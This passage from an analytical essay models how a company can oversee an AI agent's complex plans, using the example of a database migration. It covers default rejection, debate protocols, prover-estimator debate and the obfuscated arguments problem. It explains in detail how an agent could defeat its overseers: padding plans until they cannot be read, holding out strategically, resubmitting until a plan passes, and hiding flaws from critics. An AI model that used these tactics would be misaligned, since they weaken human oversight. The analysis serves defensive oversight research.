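2. A patient agent that expects to get its favourite project in the next round will wait for it.
3. A principal who is going to give way in the next round therefore gains nothing by holding out in this one, and loses time.
4. A principal who never gives way finds agreement less and less likely, until permitting everything becomes the better choice.

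In the only equilibrium outcome, the principal permits everything at the start. In the migration example, suppose the agent values approval of its readable plan at 0.8 and of its unreadable plan at 1. It will hold back the readable plan if waiting a round reduces the value of approval by less than a fifth. Li also proves that a principal who can commit does strictly better if the agent usually has several projects available and the two sides disagree about which is worst.

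The outcome can be different if the agent makes the proposals. In *The Art of Waiting* (Mallick and Teoman, 2023), the agent proposes one project at a time, and the principal accepts or rejects it. As long as the agent can make proposals in quick succession, there is an equilibrium in which the principal does as well as with commitment. If the agent proposes its favourite project too early, the principal concludes that the agent has another project that is better for the principal, and rejects the proposal. In the migration example, until the agent had waited long enough to lose a fifth of the value of approval, the manager would assume that a clearer plan existed.

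This is closer to the manager's situation, since the agent writes the plans. But Mallick and Teoman show only that such an equilibrium exists, and their proof needs further assumptions when there are more than two projects. An agent that has no clearer plan also has to wait. An AI agent may lose nothing by waiting, unless its developers reduce its reward with every round.

A company can build the refusal into its software instead of relying on the manager's patience. For example, the software could block a plan from running until a reader has passed a test on what the plan does. This commits the company only if nobody under pressure to finish the migration can switch the test off.

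### Better alternatives and better-aligned agents

Refusal needs less commitment when the company has an alternative. Suppose its engineers have a modest plan of their own, worth 6. The probability of a good plan needed to justify accepting the unreadable one rises to (6 + 90)/100 = 0.96. Even the manager with a prior of 0.95 then refuses it, because its expected value is only 5.

In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, a better outside option also improves the plans that proposers submit. Suppose the company again stands to gain or lose a million dollars, and that in equilibrium 60% of plans are good and proposers complicate only the bad ones. If the company then finds an alternative worth half a million, the manager must be 75% sure that a plan is good before approving it, up from 50%. This stricter standard makes good plans more rewarding to propose than bad ones, so proposers submit more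 of them. The manager then grows more trusting, until bad plans are equally attractive again. The share of good plans rises to about 82%, and the share of complicated plans falls from 40% to 18%. Proposers still complicate only the bad plans, so complexity falls only because fewer plans are bad.

Closer alignment between proposer and overseer can make plans both better and more complex. If the proposer gains more from an accepted good plan, it proposes more good plans. The overseer then becomes more trusting, so the proposer gains more by complicating its plans. But quality doesn't rise steadily with alignment. In the earlier numerical example, the share of good plans can climb to about 68%, then drop to about 63% when proposers start complicating good plans too and the overseer stops treating complexity as a bad sign. With almost perfect alignment, nearly all plans are good.

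So a company can't assume that its agent is getting worse just because the agent's plans are getting more complex. Asriyan and colleagues cite a study that found that American brokers with a legal duty to act in their clients' interest offered better products. Nobody has tested whether those products were also more complex. Asriyan and colleagues also warn that clients' trust in financial advisers before the financial crisis may have been unjustified, and unjustified trust encourages complexity without improving quality.

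In this model, adding a few aligned agents does not raise the overall share of good plans. Suppose that 60% of plans are good in equilibrium, and that a fifth of the agents are then replaced by aligned ones that always submit good plans. The other agents can now get away with more bad plans, so they reduce their share of good ones from 60% to 50%. The overall share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is still 60%. It rises only when more than 60% of the agents are aligned. This result assumes that the misaligned agents adjust to the manager's trust. If training has fixed their behaviour, adding aligned agents does raise the overall share.

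### Competition between AI agents

Asriyan and colleagues also find that competition leads to better and simpler products, unlike in most price models. In their model, complexity affects only how well the consumer can judge the product on offer, not whether consumers can compare sellers. A consumer who refuses the product may meet another designer, and the more likely that is, the better the consumer's outside option.

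A second agent could make default rejection credible in the same way. Suppose the manager with a prior of 0.95 has an 80% chance of getting a readable plan from another agent, with a noise of 0.05. Checking that plan and following the verdict is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 90, or 8.8. Refusing the unreadable plan is then worth 0.8 × 8.8, or about 7, which is more than the 5 from approving it. This assumes the manager still has the energy to read a second plan, which the first agent could try to prevent.

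The calculation also assumes the other agent writes differently. Two agents built on the same model, or trained in similar ways, may share a dense style. If the second plan is unreadable too, the manager might approve it anyway, which yields 5 on average. Refusing the first plan is then worthwhile only if more than about a third of the second agent's plans are readable.

Shared errors are a separate problem. If 20% of each agent's plans are bad and their errors are independent, both agents will submit a bad plan 4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, this will happen 20% of the time, and the manager may take their agreement as a sign that the plan is good. If neither agent checks the new copies, neither will expose the problem with step 147.

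If managers choose readable plans over unreadable ones and developers train on those choices, competing agents should learn to write more readable plans, even if they share an underlying model. But managers can only make this choice when one agent submits a readable plan and the other does not. A company could measure how often that happens by giving both agents the same twenty tasks.

### People outside the company

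Complexity also affects people other than the manager. In the model by Perez-Richet and Prady, it hurts the overseer and anyone who, like the customers in the migration example, would want an accept-leaning overseer to be stricter. It also hurts society when a reject-leaning overseer is already too strict by society's standards, because complexity makes such an overseer stricter still. Complexity may help society only if the overseer leans the same way as society but not strongly enough, and even then the loss of understanding may outweigh the benefit.

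Customers could therefore have more reason than the company to want default rejection. Suppose they gain only 2 from a good migration and lose 90 from a bad one. With a prior of 0.95 that the plan is good, approving an unreadable plan is worth 5 to the company but 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 90, or −2.6, to the customers. They would want the company or a regulator to bind the manager to the rule.

### Objections to default rejection

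The most obvious objection is that the rule excludes good plans that have to be complex. That loss is real, but it is smaller when the company has an alternative. If the unreadable plan is worth 10 and the engineers' plan is worth 6, refusing the unreadable plan loses 4. A company with no alternative loses the full 10, so it has more reason to check whether somebody else could read the plan.

Proposers can also aim just below the limit, as they can with any strict manager. With a prior of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9, this lets a bad plan pass about 30% of the time.

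A lower limit would reduce this, and so would an unpredictable one. Suppose the company draws a limit between 0.1 and 0.3 at random for each plan and doesn't tell the agent. A bad plan with a noise of 0.15 then has a 75% chance of being under the limit and a 15% chance of a wrong verdict, so it passes about 11% of the time. No other noise level gives it a better chance. The random limit never rejects plans with a noise below 0.1, so an agent with a good plan has more reason to make it clear.

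Managers may also fail to notice that they haven't understood a plan. Suppose the manager with a prior of 0.8 receives 100 plans with a noise of 0.45. The manager recognises 60 of them as unreadable and refuses them, but feels sure of having understood the other 40 and follows the verdict. Together, those 40 plans lose the company 148 on average. A manager who felt sure about all 100 would lose 370, so refusing unreadable plans helps, but it doesn't protect the company from plans that seem clearer than they are. The overconfidence that Jin and colleagues found suggests that managers would often make this mistake. The company should therefore test whether the manager understands a plan instead of asking.

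Finally, urgency can give an overseer reason to approve a plan they cannot understand. Suppose the old servers' contract ends on Friday and refusing the plan would lose the company 20. The bar falls to (−20 + 90)/100 = 0.7, and the manager with a prior of 0.8 approves the unreadable plan, since an expected loss of 10 is better than a certain loss of 20. Urgency can also make the plans worse, because it lowers the value of the outside option. Asriyan and colleagues cite a study in which Italian politicians proposed worse and more complex laws when they expected a short legislative session. The study's explanation was that voters had less chance to learn who was competent, but Asriyan and colleagues suggest that urgency may have contributed.

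The company can reduce the pressure by arranging a fallback early. If it can extend the contract for 5, the bar rises to 0.85 and the manager refuses again. It can also require the agent to submit plans well before the deadline, so the agent can't create the urgency itself.

### Resubmitting until a plan passes

Default rejection offers much less protection if the agent can keep trying. Suppose a bad plan has an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt. The chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To keep the total chance at 10%, the company would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 1%.

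Repeated reviews by the same manager are unlikely to be fully independent, because a manager who spotted the deletion once will look for it again. The reviews are closer to independent if the agent rewrites the plan or a different person reads it. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment at an academic conference, two review systems agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, even though each averaged the scores of at least three reviewers. New readers could similarly approve a rejected plan that hasn't improved.

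An approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good if the manager doesn't know about earlier refusals. Suppose a plan has an 80% prior chance of being good and each evaluation has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the plan passes on its first attempt, the probability that it is good rises to 97%. If the manager knows only that it passed at some point in ten attempts, the probability is about 86%, which is below the 90% required for approval, so the manager should refuse it.

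Keeping a record of refusals solves much of this. When a check errs equally in both directions, one refusal cancels one approval. A plan that failed once and then passed once is back at 80%, so it needs another approval to reach the threshold. This applies only if the agent hasn't changed what the plan does. If the agent has fixed a real flaw, the earlier refusal is weak evidence about the new version, but somebody has to confirm the fix. The company could also limit the number of attempts, since a bad plan has only a 19% chance of passing within two attempts.

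### Softer versions of the rule

The manager can return an unreadable plan for simplification instead of rejecting it. This saves any good plan that the agent can explain better. But an agent that loses nothing when a plan comes back has little reason to write clearly the first time, and each return may teach it more about what the manager notices. The company could count each return against the agent and limit the number of rewrites.

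Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* studies a related rule, a threshold with an escape clause. In the model, an agent knows more than the principal and prefers higher actions. The agent may choose any action below a threshold, or ask the principal to verify its information and allow a higher one. This is the best rule if verification is cheap enough. A company could likewise give short plans an ordinary review and allow longer ones only if the agent requests a full inspection. The comparison is loose, because the principal in the model can verify the agent's information, while the manager may still not understand the plan after a full inspection.

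The manager could also demand stronger evidence as complexity rises. With a prior of 0.8 and a bar of 0.9, one favourable verdict is enough up to a noise of about 0.31, and two independent ones are enough up to 0.4. Requiring two readers to agree excludes more good plans, but it reduces approvals of bad plans proportionally more. At a noise of 0.3, two readers both approve 49% of good plans and 9% of bad ones, compared with 70% and 30% for one reader. When the noise is close to 1/2, further readers add almost no information.

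Approving small, reversible steps reduces the loss from a bad plan but does not improve the manager's judgement. The company could let the agent copy the databases and run the old and new systems side by side for a month, keeping the old records until the trial ends. Suppose a good plan always passes the trial, while a bad plan loses 5 if the trial exposes it and the company undoes it, or 90 if the trial misses the flaw and the company goes ahead. With a prior of 0.8, the trial is worthwhile even for an unreadable plan if it exposes more than about 59% of bad plans.

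With the payoffs of 10 and −90 and a prior of 0.8, the average value of each response is:

| Manager's response | Plan with a noise of 0.3 | Plan with a noise of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Read it once, and refuse it if the verdict can't clear the bar | 0.2 | 0 |
| Require two independent readers to agree | 2.3 | 0 |
| Return it, if half of plans come back with a noise of 0.1 and the agent withdraws the rest | 2.7 | 2.7 |
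| Run a reversible trial that exposes 80% of bad plans | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The ranking depends on invented success rates, and an agent can try to undermine each one. It could rewrite a bad plan so that it looks clear, or design one that fails only after the trial. A trial also works only for steps the company can undo. The deletion in step 147 can't be undone, so somebody still has to understand that step before approving it.

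## Helping the overseer evaluate complex plans

A company can help the manager judge plans instead of restricting them. Good help lowers the evaluation noise without excluding any plan, so the company could allow all 212 steps and still catch the deletion in step 147. The help might come from a second AI system that looks for flaws, a debate between two systems, or dividing the plan into parts that people check separately, though the manager would still have something to judge in each case.

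### What the manager still has to judge

If a critic reports that step 147 deletes the old records before anyone has confirmed the new copies, the manager only has to check the order of two steps instead of searching ninety pages. A critic that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the manager has to judge how likely it was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the manager starts with a 70% probability that the plan is good, and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds the flaw in 80% of bad plans, finding nothing raises that probability to 92%. If it finds the flaw in only 30%, the probability rises to 77%.

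Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One system defends an answer and another attacks it, narrowing the dispute until a human judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives an example from code review. The reviewing system claims that a function written by the coding system returns a wrong value. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewing system disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

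The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong one. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it. But the debaters in this result have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always find the wrong step, which the manager's critic may not be able to do.

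If the company divides the plan among specialists, someone still has to judge whether the whole plan is sound, even if every part is. Small errors also add up. Suppose 40 reviewers each check one service, each has a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, and the manager requires all 40 to approve. A plan with one bad part passes less than 1% of the time, but a good plan passes only 67% of the time. If the chance of a wrong verdict rises to 5%, a good plan passes only 13% of the time. Dividing a plan therefore protects well against bad plans, but it also rejects many good ones unless each part is very easy to judge.

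### A flaw that nobody can locate

A critic may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose the agent argues that its migration will lose no customer records, and supports this with 1,000 claims that all have to be true. One of them is false. An honest critic that has seen thousands of migrations is 90% sure this one will lose records. But the critic is judging from the overall pattern, so it can't explain its judgment to the manager or identify the false claim. It can only say that any given claim has roughly a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

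The manager has time to check 20 claims, which gives a 2% chance of finding the false one. If all 20 turn out to be true, a manager who was 70% sure that the plan was good should now be 70.4% sure. The manager can't simply believe the critic's warning either, because a dishonest critic could give the same warning about a good plan and be just as vague about where the flaw was.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime, but for some such numbers nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but if it could reliably say which one as the ranges narrowed, it could find a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because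 an honest debater could probably explain to the judge why nobody can find the error.

Their debates about physics worried them more. They thought that for every physics question they were studying, a debater could construct a dishonest argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, builds on it, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will be false, and the debater can use them to support it. The debater doesn't know which ones are false, so asking it where the flaw is wouldn't help.

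This differs from padding a plan to make it slow to read. Padding works because the reader runs out of time, so a faster reader can defeat it. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' number game could have added up the figures correctly with a few more minutes. But the critic in the migration example has already read and understood all 1,000 claims. Each claim may be short and clear, so a rule requiring plain language wouldn't help. The manager could refuse every argument of this kind, but some honest arguments have the same structure. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim.

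The problem may not arise for many ordinary plans. An AI critic could check all 212 steps of the migration plan and all 22,366 pairs of steps. Checking becomes harder if a flaw depends on several steps at once, since there are already about 1.6 million groups of three. The argument that a plan is safe can also be much longer than the plan. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer through a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long for it to write out.

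Barnes and Christiano also think a judge can trust a large argument if its conclusion would be wrong only when the argument contains many flaws. Suppose the conclusion about customer records could be wrong only if at least 200 of the 1,000 claims were false. If it were wrong, checking 20 claims at random would expose a false one about 99% of the time.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, uses this idea. The proposer is the prover, and a second AI system, the estimator, plays the critic but never has to locate a flaw:

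1. The proposer makes a claim, such as "this migration will lose no records", and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The proposer says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that settle it under a rule agreed in advance.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
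4. The proposer picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains.

Each side gains what the other loses. The proposer gets a small reward at the start if its claim agrees with a random draw from the estimator's probability. After that, it gains by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. Before weighting by round, the proposer gains 0.3 on average if it predicted that the estimate was too high, and loses 0.3 on average if it predicted too low. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest proposer can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's probabilities finally conflict with each other or with the human verdict.

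The proposer no longer gains from obfuscation under these rules. Suppose a false claim rests on five subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false and assigns each an 80% chance of being true. The proposer picks one subclaim and challenges the 80% as too low, and a person then judges whether the subclaim is true. The proposer gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time, for an average gain of zero. If all five were true and the proposer knew it, the same challenge would gain 0.2 every time.

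Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest proposer can get a positive average reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that for any proposer, even one that uses obfuscated arguments, some estimator limits the proposer's average reward to roughly a fixed amount times the share of its answers that are correct. Training on these rewards should therefore favour correct answers, although the guarantee applies to the average over many questions and not to each one.

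The estimator needs more computation than the proposer. The bound on the estimator's size includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the proposer has to split each claim into only a few parts. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one.

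### Why the proof needs stable arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, a breakdown into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability differently in their 2025 preprint, which led to an error in the main theorem. They corrected the error in a revision dated July 2026.

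For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all 212 steps of a plan to be correct, ρ is 212, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step can mean a 21% chance that the plan fails.

Without stability, an estimator could be badly wrong about the main claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so an honest proposer would have only small errors to point out. The protocol therefore tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is also the drawback of default rejection.

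A migration in which every step has to work looks like a poor fit, but the agent could change the plan to keep three complete backups, any one of which can restore the records. The records would be lost only if all three backups failed, and ρ for that claim is 1. The manager could also test a claim like "backup 2 restores correctly" directly. Agents that learned to win such debates might therefore propose safer plans as well as better arguments. This is an inference from the stability condition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test it.

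### Later results

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. The opponent can show that the proposer's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using odds calculated from the argument's structure.

If the proposer falsely says that two thirds of studies support a drug when most do not, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies it cites as support, so checking one of them at random exposes a false report at least 25% of the time. If the proposer claims 50 studies out of 99, a single false report could change which side has the majority, and the opponent can reject the breakdown. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds, each debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1/64, chance of catching a false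 claim. Running 200 debates catches it about 96% of the time.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. If each claim depends on all ten of its subclaims and there are three levels, a reliable check needs on the order of 1,000 verdicts, as many as checking everything would take.

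Prover-estimator debate has had less success in practice so far. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both roles in debates about reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' average rewards remained negative or near zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

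Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training changes a model, not merely to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used only small models and shallow debates, and the larger models that served as judges gave noisy labels. They also trained the estimator directly on those labels instead of on the protocol's rewards, and included no deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment shows that small models had trouble learning the game, but it didn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

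### Whether the benefit of help lasts

If checking becomes easier, a proposer may respond by making its plans more complex. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, firms can fully offset faster search by adding delays. That result depends on rival sellers, but the models with a single proposer suggest that a proposer could offset easier checking in a similar way. The following example is inferred from those models and uses invented numbers. It is not a finding about AI agents.

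Suppose a manager with a prior of 0.7 approves everything once the noise exceeds 0.3, and doesn't count complexity against a plan. A clear plan has a noise of 0.1, and every 30 pages of padding add another 0.1. The company then introduces a critic that halves the noise of any plan:

| Situation | Padding in a bad plan | Noise | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, free padding | Just over 60 pages | Just over 0.3 | 100% |
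| Critic, before the proposer adapts | Just over 60 pages | About 0.15 | About 15% |
| Critic, free padding | Just over 150 pages | Just over 0.3 | 100% |
| Critic, at most 60 pages of padding allowed | 60 pages | 0.15 | 15% |
| Critic, each page costs the proposer 1% of the value of approval | None | 0.05 | 5% |

If the proposer can pad a plan without limit or penalty, and the manager approves plans that are too complex to evaluate, padding fully cancels the critic's benefit. A limit on length preserves the benefit, at least if the proposer can't add complexity in some other way. Under a limit on noise, the proposer can still cancel the benefit by padding the plan until it is just under the limit, so the company would have to lower the limit as the critic improves.

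If the proposer is penalised for padding, a critic can remove the incentive to pad altogether. With a penalty of 1% of the value of approval per page, 60 pages of padding are worthwhile without a critic, but the penalty for the 150 pages needed with a critic is greater than the value of approval. Padding takes a language model almost no effort, so the company would have to create this penalty by penalising length in training.

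Offsetting is also less likely if the manager leans toward rejecting plans and can see how much complexity the proposer added, because all proposers then keep their plans simple. If the manager can't see the added complexity, a proposer with a bad plan can still bring the noise back to just below the manager's cutoff.

A critic that reads 600 pages as accurately as 60 makes padding useless, but a proposer might then switch to flaws that are hard to locate. Li and colleagues' lower bound suggests how little effort this could take. If every claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, each further level of subclaims multiplies the necessary checks by ten, so adding one level cancels out a tenfold reduction in the effort of checking. Their protocol prevents this by fixing the number of levels and the permitted sensitivity in advance, which in effect requires the argument, rather than the plan,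 to be simple.

### When the helper shares the proposer's errors or interests

A critic built on the same model as the agent may miss the same flaws. Suppose it finds 80% of the flaws that engineers plant in test plans, but only 20% of those in the agent's own plans, because the agent has already removed the ones this model can recognise. If 70% of the agent's plans are good, a plan in which the critic finds no flaws has about a 74% chance of being good. A company that relied on the 80% detection rate from the test plans would put that chance at 92%. The company should therefore test the critic on mistakes the agent has made.

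Similarity between the critic and the agent helps if the agent knows about a flaw and hides it, since a critic with the same knowledge is more likely to recognise it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof depends on a version of this, because it lets the estimator draw on the proposer's abilities. A company might therefore want one critic based on the agent's model to find flaws the agent hid, and another from a different developer to find flaws it missed.

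Neither critic removes the human judge's own errors. In prover-estimator debate, the proposer chooses which subclaim goes to the next round, so it could steer the debate towards a question that people usually get wrong. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether the estimator could prevent this. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

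A critic may also benefit when the manager approves the plan. If a developer trains the critic on managers' satisfaction, for example, it may get a better rating for staying silent about step 147 than for delaying the migration. Debate avoids this by giving the critic whatever the proposer loses. But a critic that gains from every refusal has a reason to attack good plans too, and it takes little effort to warn vaguely of a hidden flaw.

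The company could ask the critic for the probability that the plan will fail and score that estimate against what happens. This is better than rewarding only objections that the manager can verify, because an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument has only a vague warning to offer and would get no reward. For the migration, though, the company would learn whether the plan fails only by carrying it out.
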